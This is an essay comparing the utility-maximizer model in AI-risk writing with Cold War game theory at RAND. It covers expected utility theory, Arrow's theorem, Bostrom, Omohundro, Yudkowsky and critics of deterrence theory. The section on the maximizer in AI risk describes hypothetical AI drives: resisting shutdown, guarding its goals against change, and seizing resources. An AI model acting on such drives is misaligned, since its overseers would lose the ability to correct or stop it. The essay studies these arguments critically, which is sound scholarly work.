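# Does the Utility-Maximizer Model in AI Risk Repeat the Mistakes of Cold War Rationality?

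## Expected utility, RAND and the maximizing agent in AI risk

Expected utility theory is a mathematical account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It gives each possible outcome a number, weights that number by the outcome's probability, and ranks the options by their totals. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in the 1940s. In the following years, analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization that at first worked for the Air Force, used the theory to think about nuclear war, along with game theory, which had developed alongside it. Since about 2007, writers on artificial intelligence have used expected utility theory to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Many picture the AI as a maximizer, an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

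Critics of this "optimizer model" argue that it repeats the faults of Cold War strategic thought: it is too abstract, fixates on worst cases, and leaves no room for judging whether a goal makes sense in a given situation. Defenders reply that the maximizer is an idealization, or an end point that real systems may approach as they become more capable, rather than a forecast. A shared origin would not settle the dispute, since an argument can draw on RAND's work without relying on whatever was wrong with it. The answer therefore depends largely on what the later writers took from the earlier ones, starting with the mathematics.

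### What the theorem shows

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, each weighted by its probability. The philosopher Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, starts from a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected value in money is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3, so someone who cared only about money, and about every pound equally, would take it. But suppose the bettor's last £4 is her bus fare home. On her own scale, staying out of the bet might count 0, winning £10 might count 6, and walking home in the rain −8. The expected utility of betting is then 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−8) = −1, and she keeps her money. The general formula is the same sum, taken over all the possible states of the world:

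$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,U(a,s)$$

Here p(s) is the probability the agent gives to state s, and U(a,s) is the utility of the outcome if she takes action a in that state.

The obvious complaint is that the 6 and the −8 came from nowhere. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944, with the proof added in 1947) von Neumann and Morgenstern got such numbers out of something less mysterious, an agent's preferences between gambles. Modern textbooks usually state their conditions on those preferences as four axioms:

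- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot compare a life in law with a life in music, and is not indifferent either, fails this.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, she will give up B for a high enough chance of A with C as the alternative, and will keep B if that chance is low enough. A planner who would accept no risk of nuclear war, however tiny and for whatever gain, breaks this one.
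- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still prefers it when some lottery may first replace both of them with the same third thing.

The theorem is that an agent whose preferences meet all four conditions ranks gambles as if by expected utility. That is, there is some utility function for which she prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility.

The construction is short enough to sketch. Give the best outcome in play the number 1 and the worst 0. For anything in between, the axioms guarantee some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that thing for certain and taking a p chance of the best outcome against a 1 − p chance of the worst. That p is its utility. Independence then allows one to swap outcomes for their equivalent gambles inside more complicated gambles, until every option has boiled down to a single chance of the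 best outcome, and the agent prefers whichever chance is higher. The bettor with the bus fare becomes indifferent when the chance of heads reaches 4/7, about 57%. So keeping her money has a utility of 4/7 on this scale, and a fair coin offers her only 1/2. (The old numbers describe the same preferences: add 8 to each and divide by 14. The absolute size of a utility means nothing.)

The theorem applies only to agents whose preferences satisfy its axioms. It gives no reason to think that any real agent, human or artificial, has such preferences, and experiments suggest that people often do not. Bales distinguishes the claim that a future AI will contain an explicit utility function and calculate with it from the weaker claim that it will act as if it did. For agents that satisfy the axioms, the theorem supports only the weaker claim, and it does not determine what those agents prefer.

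### Arrow's summer at RAND

The economist Kenneth Arrow, who later won a Nobel Prize, spent the summer of 1948 at RAND in Santa Monica, California. In *An Interview with Kenneth J. Arrow*, he told Kelly (1987) that the Air Force wanted someone to tell it what was going on in the world, "so they took all these wild characters ..." Many people there were working on game theory, especially zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

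In the popular version, RAND gave the young Arrow the job of writing a utility function for the Soviet Union. Snow (2025), in *Nuclear Rationality*, gives roughly this account, drawing on the scholar S. M. Amadae. There, Arrow is a 27-year-old summer intern with a simple assignment, to represent mathematically what the Soviet Union would do. Arrow's own account is a little different, and it suggests that people at RAND did ask questions.

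Olaf Helmer, a philosopher at RAND, asked what it meant to give a country a utility function. His colleagues were applying game theory to relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, using utilities as the payoffs, but von Neumann and Morgenstern had derived utilities from the preferences of an individual. Arrow answered that economists had already dealt with this through Abram Bergson's social welfare function, which combined the utilities of many people into one number for society. Helmer asked him to write that up, so Arrow's assignment was to explain how the Soviet Union could have a utility function at all.

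As Arrow wrote the explanation, he found that it didn't work. A natural way to rank options for a whole society is to take a majority vote on each pair, but Arrow already knew that this could produce inconsistent rankings. Snow gives an example. Alice ranks cold war first, then disarmament, then hot war. Bob ranks disarmament first, then hot war, then cold war. Charlie ranks hot war first, then cold war, then disarmament. Two of the three prefer cold war to disarmament, two prefer disarmament to hot war, and two prefer hot war to cold war. The group's preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity, so no utility function can represent them.

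Arrow tried other voting rules, then saw a general proof one night when he was sleeping badly. In its now standard form, the theorem is that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also respecting unanimous preferences, comparing any two options only by how people rank those two, and giving no one person the power to dictate the result. The proof became Arrow's dissertation and then the book *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). In its obituary of Arrow, RAND (2017) also traces the dissertation to conversations there.

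One way out of Arrow's theorem is dictatorship. As Arrow told Kelly, letting one person decide raises no particular problem. By that reasoning, Stalin's Soviet Union was a better candidate for having a utility function than the democracy that was studying it. But Helmer's doubt was a good one and applied to both states, because the mathematics covered an agent with a single consistent set of preferences, and the analysts had assumed without argument that a state was such an agent.

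### Cold War rationality

Game theory at RAND belonged to a wider outlook that Erickson, Klein, Daston and colleagues (2013) call Cold War rationality in *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*. The book's summary defines it as "optimizing, formal, algorithmic, and mechanical." They date it from roughly the end of the Second World War to the early 1980s and place it mainly in the American human sciences, with centers including RAND and the Cowles Commission in Chicago, the economics institute where Arrow had his regular job. They discuss Morgenstern, the nuclear strategists Herman Kahn and Thomas Schelling, and Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organizations, among others.

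*The historical contingency of rationality* (van Dongen, 2014), a review of the book, explains what the adjectives mean. A complete set of rules covers every possible situation, and the rules do not depend on who is deciding or on the context. The rational actor follows them much as a machine processes code, without consciously weighing the case. The book's title refers to the loss of judgment, which was part of an older notion of reason but not of the new rationality. Judgment here means the ability to see what matters in a particular situation, and whether a rule or goal makes sense there at all.

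Expected utility fits this description closely, but the historians also describe a belief that the rules, once found, deserved trust with momentous decisions. One can accept the theorem as mathematics and still think that no president should hand a nuclear decision to a formula. The historians also describe a habit of assuming that the other side reasoned in the same way. Van Dongen remarks that this norm of rationality was pretty much absent in the Soviet Union, while American game theorists presumed that the Soviets would follow the same logical schemas as the Americans.

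### The maximizer in AI risk

The philosopher Bostrom (2003) described the most famous maximizer in the AI literature without appealing to von Neumann. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked readers to imagine a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, the machine results from a well-meaning team's mistake, and it turns first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the example to many more readers.

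Bostrom's 2003 paper does not use expected utility. He argued informally that a system whose top goal is X will not rationally change that goal to Y if it can see that wanting Y instead would make X less likely. He limited this argument to systems with a definite, clearly identified top goal and said that it need not apply to humans, who have competing drives and may have no top goal. He also recommended building machines with this explicit goal structure so that a friendly goal would stay fixed.

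The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro openly brought von Neumann's ideas into the study of AI risk. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) wrote that self-improvement causes systems to converge on an architecture that arises from von Neumann's work on microeconomics, and to show four "natural drives": efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The basic AI drives*, the paper that gave the idea its usual name, Omohundro (2008) explained that by "drives" he meant tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted."

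The reasoning is easiest to follow in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short talk from March 2008 that uses a chess-playing robot as its example. If the robot can rewrite its own software, any improvement helps in every later game, so it has strong reason to improve itself. A bad rewrite that changed its goal would do damage for just as long, so it also has reason to be clear about its goals. Realistic systems have conflicting goals (in the talk, playing chess and playing checkers), and economists use a utility function to weigh them.

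Here Omohundro introduced what he called the "remarkable expected utility theorem," crediting von Neumann and later extensions. In his summary, an agent that does not behave as if it maximizes expected utility is vulnerable to exploitation, meaning it can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. Markets and natural selection work against such inconsistencies only where a competitor is currently exploiting them. A machine that examined its own structure could look for all of them in advance, and it would have an incentive to remove them where this did not take too many resources. Omohundro concluded that the limit of this process is "to behave as a rational economic agent."

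Omohundro's drives then follow quickly. A robot that has been switched off can't win any more games, so it will try to stop people from switching it off. It will also protect its utility function, because with a different one it would pursue a different goal. Space, time, energy and matter are useful for almost any goal, so it will try to get them. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions to the drive to protect the utility function, and one resembles RAND's thinking about deterrence in the 1950s. An agent might give itself a desire to retaliate even when doing so would harm it, and reveal this to its rivals to deter them.

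Omohundro's summary combines the representation theorem, which concerns agents that already satisfy the axioms, with the claim that agents who break the axioms lose out, which needs separate arguments. Even granting both, *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that an agent that would be exploitable unless it maximized utility will not necessarily become a maximizer. The theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become one. The most alarming step, the robot that resists the off switch, hardly needs the theorem. A goal that extends into the future and some ability to foresee consequences would be enough.

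Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this material into two theses that much of the later discussion uses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He allowed some exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not remain intelligent for long. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different goals would want many of the same means, such as resources, survival, better technology, improved thinking and the preservation of their final goals. Bostrom called Omohundro's papers pioneering but thought the word "drive" was misleading because it suggests a psychological tug. People with all sorts of aims have reason to file their tax returns, for example, but we wouldn't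 describe that as a drive.

Together, the theses generalize the paperclip story. Intelligence alone would not give an agent decent goals. A powerful agent could also take things people need, even if its goal sounded harmless.

Bostrom did not rely on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for either the orthogonality thesis or the instrumental convergence thesis. The nearest philosophical support he cited for orthogonality was David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, and he argued for each convergent instrumental goal separately. He even denied that the threat of exploitation gives agents a general reason to remove every inconsistency in their beliefs. An agent loses little by keeping some inconsistencies if it expects to meet no cunning bookmakers or has a policy of not betting.

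One of his footnotes does depend on expected utility. Suppose a maximizer wants only 32 paperclips and has made them, but can't be perfectly sure that all 32 meet the specification. Say it puts the probability at 0.999, and another round of inspection would raise this to 0.9999. The gain is only 0.0009 of the value of success, but if inspecting again has no downside for the agent and no other action has a higher expected utility, it inspects again, and goes on acquiring resources for further inspections. The strict definition of a maximizer produces the trouble in this case. A person would have stopped, and a merely purposeful agent with a modest goal might have stopped too.

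Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made the fullest of these attempts to justify the model itself in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He began by asking, as a skeptic would, why an AI would care which formalism is popular with academics. His answer relies on coherence, meaning preferences consistent enough to be described by a single utility function. In his example, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She has a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. She then accepts a free swap to onion and another to mushroom, so she ends up with mushroom again and has lost a penny. Yudkowsky also mentioned Omohundro's version of the same circle, which uses taxi rides around the San Francisco Bay.

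A harder case, the Allais paradox, concerns independence. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first choice requires U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m). The second requires 0.45 × U($5m) > 0.5 × U($1m), or U($1m) < 0.9 × U($5m).

Yudkowsky showed how this inconsistency could lose the subject money. In his example, a coin toss decides whether she gets nothing or gets to play, and a switch determines whether playing means the certain million or the 90% gamble. Before the toss, she is choosing between the 50% and 45% chances and prefers the 45% chance, so she pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If she wins the toss, she is choosing between the certain million and the 90% chance, so she pays another penny to move the switch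 back. If she loses, she gets nothing and has spent one penny. In either case, she would have had more money if she had left the switch alone.

From such examples Yudkowsky concluded that a sufficiently advanced machine intelligence might by default look to us, at least approximately, as though it had probabilities and a utility function, provided we could not see it going in circles. He conceded that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation and that his demonstrations were not proofs. For the real argument he pointed to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which roughly shows that any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some prior or does worse than a rule that does. As a commenter beneath the essay insists, he did not invoke von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. His argument therefore descends less directly from their 1944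 work than Omohundro's does, though there is still a connection, since Wald recommended Arrow to the Cowles Commission. This lineage does not show whether the argument is right or wrong.

Bales traces this argument from Omohundro through Yudkowsky, though he thinks its simple form fails. He sets out two premises, that agents that break the axioms can be exploited and that highly capable AI will not be exploitable. He then adds a third, that knowing a system acts as if it maximizes expected utility helps predict what it will do. The bare argument does not need this third premise, but anyone worried about AI does, because a system's choices might fit some utility function perfectly without anyone knowing which one.

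## The charge of inheritance and its first round in the 1960s

A shared ancestor is not much of an accusation. Critics of the optimizer model mean something stronger, that assumptions which misled RAND's analysts are now misleading people who think about AI. They seldom set the charge out in steps, but it needs something like these four:

1. Treating governments as maximizers led RAND's analysts into identifiable errors.
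2. Arguments for AI risk rely on the same assumptions.
3. Nothing about AI makes those assumptions safer.
4. So the arguments for AI risk probably contain similar errors.

This is an argument from experience, so it can raise suspicion but can't show that any particular claim about AI is wrong. It also can't show that AI is safe, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The argument depends largely on whether the model led people into their mistakes. People who use a model can go wrong for unrelated reasons, as American officials did when they believed in a missile gap that did not exist.

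A strategist who modeled the Cold War as a game assumed that each government had one consistent set of preferences, that it would act to satisfy them, and that the analyst knew roughly what they were. Omohundro and Yudkowsky kept the first two assumptions when they wrote about advanced AI. They did not need the third, because instrumental convergence is a claim about agents with almost any goals. So an error that came from misjudging what the Soviets wanted would not carry over to AI, but one that came from treating a divided government as a single calculating agent might. A common argument is that the assumptions are safer for AI because engineers build AI systems by optimization, which nobody does with people or governments.

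### When an idea's origin counts against it

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, shows why this is a mistake. Amadae (2018) points out in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* that George Dantzig developed it for military logistics problems such as the Berlin airlift, and that it is mathematically equivalent to the theory of two-person zero-sum games. Airlines now use it to schedule crews, and its military origin has no bearing on whether those schedules are good. Similarly, anyone can check the proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, whatever its origin.

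The origins of a claim matter more when little else supports it. If the only reason to believe a forecast is that a certain method produced it, the method's record is the best evidence available of whether the forecast is reliable. The history of an assumption can also show that nobody ever justified it for its current use. Olaf Helmer exposed such a gap when he asked Arrow how a country could have a utility function.

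It therefore matters whether the later writers gave their own reasons, and to some extent they did. The argument from exploitation, whatever its merits, is a reason to think that capable machines would be coherent. It does not depend on whether nuclear deterrence worked, so critics have to answer it directly. The history is a stronger objection to writers who adopt the maximizer because it is the standard model of a rational agent, without explaining why an AI would resemble it.

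### Who makes which part of the charge

The historians' part concerns nuclear strategy. S. M. Amadae has made the most ambitious attempt to trace a policy to a model. In *Deterrence*, a chapter of *Prisoners of Reason*, Amadae (2015) asks how Jimmy Carter, who became president hoping to wind down the arms race, came to sign a 1980 directive preparing the United States to fight and prevail in a long nuclear war.

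Amadae's answer depends on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual attack. On her account, Thomas Schelling used this game to defend mutual assured destruction, a standoff in which each side could absorb a first strike and still destroy the other. But once deterrence has failed, destroying the other country achieves nothing except killing innocent people. An agent who cares only about consequences would not do it, so the threat isn't credible. The problem became acute under President Carter, because nobody could imagine so scrupulous a man presiding over the slaughter. The remedy within the theory was to give retaliation a purpose by planning to win at every level of conflict. Amadae calls this posture NUTS, for nuclear utilization targeting selection, and thinks that anyone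 who accepts game theory as a complete account of rational action will end up adopting it.

The logic is clear enough, but her history is also consistent with another cause. She attributes the change in Carter's White House to the doctrine of James Schlesinger, a RAND alumnus who had already helped bring limited nuclear options into American planning as defense secretary in 1974. Brian Auten, whose book on Carter's conversion she disputes, thinks the president's team simply learned how the balance of power worked. It is hard to tell from this how much of the change was due to the prisoner's dilemma and how much to a persistent official.

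Amadae's 2018 chapter comes nearer to AI. She argues that Cold War theorists turned rational choice into rule-following that requires no understanding of the problem, so a machine could in principle do it as well as a person. She connects this with military command systems in which people and machines would share control during a nuclear war. Her subject is what the theory did to nuclear policy and the idea of agency, rather than the reasoning of people who fear advanced AI. Erickson, Klein, Daston and colleagues don't address that reasoning either, and their history of Cold War rationality stops in the early 1980s. The link to AI risk has to come from other writers. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht is one critic who connects postwar decision theory with modern computing, and his complaint is mainly about judgment.

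The technology researcher Nathan Matias draws a different link, having read the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson's *Strange Stability* (2025) with AI in mind. Wilson describes experts who advised the government, publicly campaigned for arms control and privately worked for weapons makers. In one episode, the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin sent *Scientific American* a draft article in favor of a weapon, and the editors steered them into writing one against it. Later scientists saw the two as models of independence, unaware that both had contracts with the arms industry.

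In *Strange Stability*, an August 2026 essay named after the book, Matias suggests that "safety" and "alignment" may now work as "stability" did then, as words that industry insiders can define to suit themselves. He also wonders whether well-funded people who warn of an AI apocalypse want something like the military-industrial complex, with its job security. He acknowledges that his own campaign for independent evaluation of AI is also a financial argument.

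Matias's charge is about experts' interests, and it is independent of the charge about the model, since experts could profit from a flawless theory or lose money by promoting a bad one. It is a reasonable consideration when deciding how far to trust an expert's unsupported forecast, but using it to show that AI is harmless would be a genetic fallacy. Both charges involve a lack of cases, which gives self-interest more influence on forecasts and makes a wrong model harder to detect. Matias cites a naval officer's review of Wilson's book, in which the officer points out that policymakers feel they must rely on speculative forecasts when weapons are rarely used.

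"Cold War rationality" may also not have been a single tradition. In *A Tale of Two Rationalities*, Foka-Kavalieraki (2025) separates an axiomatic tradition, centered on Princeton, RAND and the Cowles Commission, from an empirical one in the University of Chicago's economics department. Chicago's Milton Friedman wanted to judge theories by their predictions and complained that economists had come to value mathematical elegance for its own sake. The two groups could be hostile to each other. In 1963 the Chicago-school economist Ronald Coase wrote a report for RAND recommending that the government auction radio frequencies, and RAND suppressed it. Foka-Kavalieraki objects that later critics of rational choice often blamed Chicago for assumptions that belonged to the axiomatic tradition.

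The paper is openly sympathetic to Chicago, and it draws the line rather sharply, given that the Cowles Commission spent years at the same university and Friedman often went to its seminars. But it raises a difficulty for the charge of inheritance. Friedman's student Gary Becker allowed that people might want anything, whether selfish, altruistic or spiteful, and used "rational" only for how they pursued it. That resembles the separation of intelligence from goals in Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. RAND's analysts shared this assumption, but that doesn't make it a RAND product, since RAND's rivals also held it and Bostrom himself connected it with Hume.

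People in the axiomatic tradition also disagreed about what to do with it, and a game theorist led the attack on the nuclear strategists.

### Rapoport and Green against the strategists

Tomas Rangil (2006) lists the mathematical biologist Anatol Rapoport and Schelling as members of the same early group of conflict researchers. Schelling calls one of Rapoport's essays "magnificent" in his best-known book. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), Rapoport was writing about colleagues and about mathematics that he used himself. Slee (2007), in a note written after Rapoport's death, stresses that Rapoport did not oppose game theory. Rapoport argued with RAND's technicians in their own terms and showed what their approach missed.

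The book begins with a critique of theories of rational decision, moves to the pitfalls of strategic thinking, and ends with a plea for understanding between the United States and the Soviet Union. Rapoport wrote that a chess player who began to see the pieces as living souls, and noticed that White and Black had more in common with each other than with the players, would lose all interest in who won. He also observed that almost everyone who wrote about nuclear war, including people who were explaining how to win one, had come to say that nobody could win.

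The chess passage describes how a strategist who thinks as a player could lose sight of the people on the board, even with every payoff right. Drawing on archival evidence, *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) finds that people at RAND rarely discussed ethics and that the early strategists used almost no moral language. It also finds that they were not a collection of Dr. Strangeloves. Many had fled the Second World War or lived through its horrors, and moral reflection emerged in the mid-1950s when they together played RAND's Cold War Game, a political and military exercise with human players.

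The comparison is helpful because the institution stayed the same while the method changed. It suggests that something about formal analysis kept moral questions out, though a game around a table differs from a calculation in many other ways, including that the players have to look at each other.

The political scientist Philip Green was harsher and attacked the strategists' scholarship. Green made a version of the case in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay in the January 1964 issue of the magazine *Dissent*, before publishing *Deadly Logic*, a book on deterrence theory, in 1966. Much of the essay is about Herman Kahn, who claimed, based on a RAND civil defense study, that the United States could survive a nuclear war. Green found that Kahn's figures for a "likely" attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million dead on different pages. Kahn had also admitted that the study did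 not examine how the effects of an attack would interact. He was confident that a country could cope with the radioactivity, the physical destruction or the casualties separately, but had some doubts about whether it could cope with all three at once.

Green then turned to game theory. To compare strategies, an analyst needs numbers for the values at stake. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown that such numbers were possible in theory, but Green saw no reason to believe that anyone could find them for the kinds of goods involved in national survival. The strategists agreed that nuclear conflict was not zero-sum, since both sides could lose. Such games usually have a range of reasonable outcomes that the players must bargain over, so predicting the result would require a complete psychological and economic profile of each side. The theory was also static, whereas in a real conflict people's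 values change as their expectations do, and they may not know what game they were in until it is over.

Schelling had tried to avoid the bargaining problem with experiments. In one, two people who couldn't communicate each divided $100 into two piles, and they got the money only if their divisions matched. Most chose an even split. Schelling thought enemies might find obvious stopping points in the same way, such as the line between using nuclear weapons and not using them. Green replied that the subjects shared a culture, had no quarrel and risked very little. The psychologist Morton Deutsch had created something like real hostility in similar experiments and reached opposite conclusions.

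Green's deepest objection was to the assumption that governments are rational in the way deterrence requires. Most decision-makers in every major nuclear power would have to act rationally most of the time, and toward the particular ends of deterrence. Green thought this was a heroic assumption, because even at its most orderly the American government was divided by rival ideas about the national interest. An analyst who assumed that the nation valued only what deterrence protects would inevitably conclude that deterrence was rational.

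Only some of these objections support the charge of inheritance. Kahn's casualty figures were poorly supported by evidence, but someone who had never heard of utility functions could have produced them. Green also accused the strategists of using their expertise to gain influence, a complaint Matias repeated sixty years later. The objections that do concern the model are about putting a value on national survival and treating a government as one agent with settled values. Helmer had already raised the second issue.

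### The strategists reply

Albert Wohlstetter, a leading RAND analyst, answered the critics of game theory in the essay "Sin and Games in America" (1964). His general attitude is clear from a magazine article of the year before, which Green quotes. Wohlstetter was annoyed that the scientists who met at the Pugwash conferences on disarmament spoke as authorities on nuclear war when, to his knowledge, none of them had made an empirical study of the military operations it was likely to involve. Green thought this absurd, because nobody had data on nuclear war. In his view, a computer did not make Kahn's studies any more empirical than Bertrand Russell's opinions.

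Green was right about whole wars but less so about their parts, because an analyst can measure how far a bomber flies or estimate how many bombers would survive an attack on their base. If, as Wohlstetter implied, his recommendations really rested on such work, then game theory deserves less credit for RAND's successes and less blame for its failures, and there would be fewer errors for anyone to inherit.

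Before either book came out, Schelling (1960) had explained his approach in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He assumed that the parties to a conflict consciously calculate their advantages according to an explicit and consistent set of values. He immediately called this a serious restriction and said the results might be a good approximation of real behavior or a caricature. He made the assumption anyway because he considered it "a productive one." It let the analyst work through a problem from each participant's position and discard inconsistent courses of action. He said readers should treat the results as a benchmark and judge how far real behavior departed from it.

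He also anticipated, and perhaps answered, the complaint that governments are not single agents. He wrote that irrationality can mean muddled values, bad calculation or garbled messages, and that it sometimes merely reflects a decision made by many people who want different things. A theorist who starts by assuming full rationality can add these complications one at a time.

The assumption led Schelling to some new and surprising conclusions. Being rational, or even being able to communicate, is not always an advantage. A small child who can't understand a threat is hard to deter. The secret ballot protects voters from threats because they can't prove how they voted. In the preface to the 1980 edition, Schelling recalled a visit from John Strachey, a former British minister who was writing a book on disarmament. Strachey had known that enemies could have interests in common, but until he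 read Schelling he had thought those interests could be separated from the conflict. Game theory corrected this mistake about the Cold War, and any assessment of the model's errors should also credit it with that correction.

Schelling's defense works only while people treat the benchmark as only a benchmark. Green complained that Schelling himself forgot to do this. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, tacit bargains were possible ways to organize the world, but in the later writings on arms control they became the best ways, and Schelling treated general disarmament with disdain. The worry is fair, because Schelling had said that pure theory and practical problems were never separate in his thinking. The defense also has a logical gap, because adopting an assumption for its productivity provides no evidence that it is true. Anyone who uses it to forecast what Moscow or a machine will do has to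 find that evidence elsewhere.

By 1968 there was enough of this argument for the international relations scholar Hedley Bull to survey it in *Strategic Studies and Its Critics* (Bull, 1968). He noted that critics had attacked the civilian strategists' methods, their usefulness and even their integrity. He thought some of the attacks too scurrilous to deserve an answer and others important. He also saw that better methods would not end the quarrel, because people disagree about whether it is respectable to ask what a state should do with its military force, a problem that medicine and architecture do not have. A pacifist and a Pentagon planner could accept all the same theorems and still disagree about whether the country needs experts in applying them.

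A smaller exchange, in the letters column of The New York Review of Books, addressed the model more directly. D. W. Harding had reviewed some of Rapoport's books there, and the mathematician Morton Davis wrote in to defend game theory. Davis insisted that the theory takes the players' attitudes as given, whether they are hostile, compassionate or a mixture, and that whoever applies it must first decide whether it fits the situation. Harding answered that he had never supposed game theory was meant to provide morals. Davis had identified the distinction between a method and its application, and defenders of game theory were still relying on it fifty years later.

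### Later verdicts on deterrence theory

In *Should Strategic Studies Survive?*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1997) partly agrees with both sides. He says that in its enthusiasm for science the field developed a "scientistic strain" and overreached, but that it improved later when scholars did more comparative history. He also explains why deduction was attractive. There had never been a nuclear war in which both sides could strike, so no historical record could contradict an elegant theory, and a few assumptions seemed to explain a great deal. Military experience counted for little. Alain Enthoven, one of the Pentagon's young civilian analysts, told an officer, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Nobody has encountered a superintelligent agent either, so this part of the comparison with AI seems fair.

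How much the theory influenced events is still in dispute. Amadae quotes two political scientists, Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal, who wrote in 1989 that no other theoretical perspective had come near its impact on American foreign policy. More recent historical work makes that harder to believe. *The Revolution that Failed*, by Brendan Rittenhouse Green (not the Philip Green of the 1960s), is about why the superpowers kept competing when, in theory, mutual assured destruction had made competition pointless. Mahnken, in *Book Review Roundtable*, introduces the book in terms of a gap between theory and practice. According to a review in War on the Rocks, Green's explanation is that policymakers doubted their arsenals would survive an attack, and strategists could never be sure that the other side believed in mutual destruction at all. If governments were not following the theory, it can't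 have done much to keep the peace or create the danger.

One of the strategists' most durable ideas hardly needed game theory. An essay in The New York Review of Books, drawing on Lawrence Freedman's history of nuclear strategy, praises Bernard Brodie most highly, because he saw from the start that the main purpose of armed forces would now be to avert wars rather than to win them. Brodie was a political scientist who knew military history, but he is an awkward hero for critics of formal methods. According to Betts, he urged students of strategy in 1949 to learn from economics, though he was not entirely pleased when they did.

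An argument about von Neumann provides the most direct test of whether the model itself was at fault. He believed that nuclear war with the Soviet Union was practically inevitable and that the United States should therefore attack first. Field (2014, *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur*) takes the absence of such a war as evidence against game theory, which he thinks offers little guidance about conflict. He thinks deterrence worked because people are human, not because they are entirely rational.

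The political scientist Frank Zagare disagrees. Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, compares Field's inference to giving up engineering because a badly designed bridge fell down. He then tries to show that rational players could have kept the peace. Two games matter here. In both, each country chooses whether to wait or attack, and the numbers give its ranking of the four possible results, with 4 the best:

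| Result for a country | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| It attacks and the other waits | 4 | 4 |
| Both wait | 3 | 3 |
| Both attack | 2 | 1 |
| It waits and the other attacks | 1 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, attacking is better if the other side waits (4 against 3) and better if the other side attacks (2 against 1). So two rational countries attack each other and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by waiting. Field thought von Neumann saw the Cold War this way. Zagare doubts it, but he accepts the rankings for the sake of argument and changes the game only by giving a country that waited and was attacked a chance to retaliate.

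Suppose A attacks and B has waited. B gets 2 if it retaliates, which leads to the "both attack" result, and 1 if it does nothing, so it retaliates. A then also gets 2, but would have gotten 3 by waiting. So if each country intends to wait, and to retaliate if attacked, neither has a reason to start a war. Peace is now a rational outcome, even though the preferences are exactly those of the prisoner's dilemma.

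If the countries rank the outcomes as in chicken, B's threat to retaliate is not credible. After an attack, B gets 1 from retaliating and 2 from giving in, so B gives in, and whichever country strikes first wins. Zagare thinks that this was Schelling's model of the Cold War, and that Schelling could get deterrence out of it only by assuming that governments were rational when they faced a threat and irrational when they had to carry one out. A theorist who can change assumptions in this way can explain any outcome. (Amadae, another of Schelling's harshest critics, disagrees about the game and says he defended deterrence with the prisoner's dilemma.) Zagare also cites large statistical studies that cast doubt on the tactics Schelling drew from chicken. Morgenstern, who had helped to invent game theory, thought such advice would be dangerous if it influenced policy.

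Zagare shows that game theory is compatible with the long peace, which is enough to answer Field's claim that it predicted a catastrophe. He doesn't fully explain why the superpowers ended up with peace, because mutual attack is also a rational outcome in the game with retaliation. A country that expects an immediate attack gains nothing by waiting. It is also easier to add the right move to the game when one already knows the outcome. The bridge comparison is a little generous for the same reason, since engineers can point to a great many bridges that have stood up and nuclear strategists have only one Cold War.

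Even so, his example shows the kind of error that the charge of inheritance depends on, one that a careful person could make while reasoning correctly. An analyst who left out retaliation would conclude that both countries should attack, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the missing move because the arithmetic would be right.

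## Abstraction: what the model leaves out

Abstraction means leaving features of the real thing out of a model. All models do this, so it isn't a fault in itself. A driver can reach Santa Monica using a road map that leaves out the trees, but might not if the map leaves out a collapsed bridge. An omission matters if restoring the missing feature would change the conclusion. Retaliation was a serious omission because adding that one move to Zagare's game made peace possible where war had been certain.

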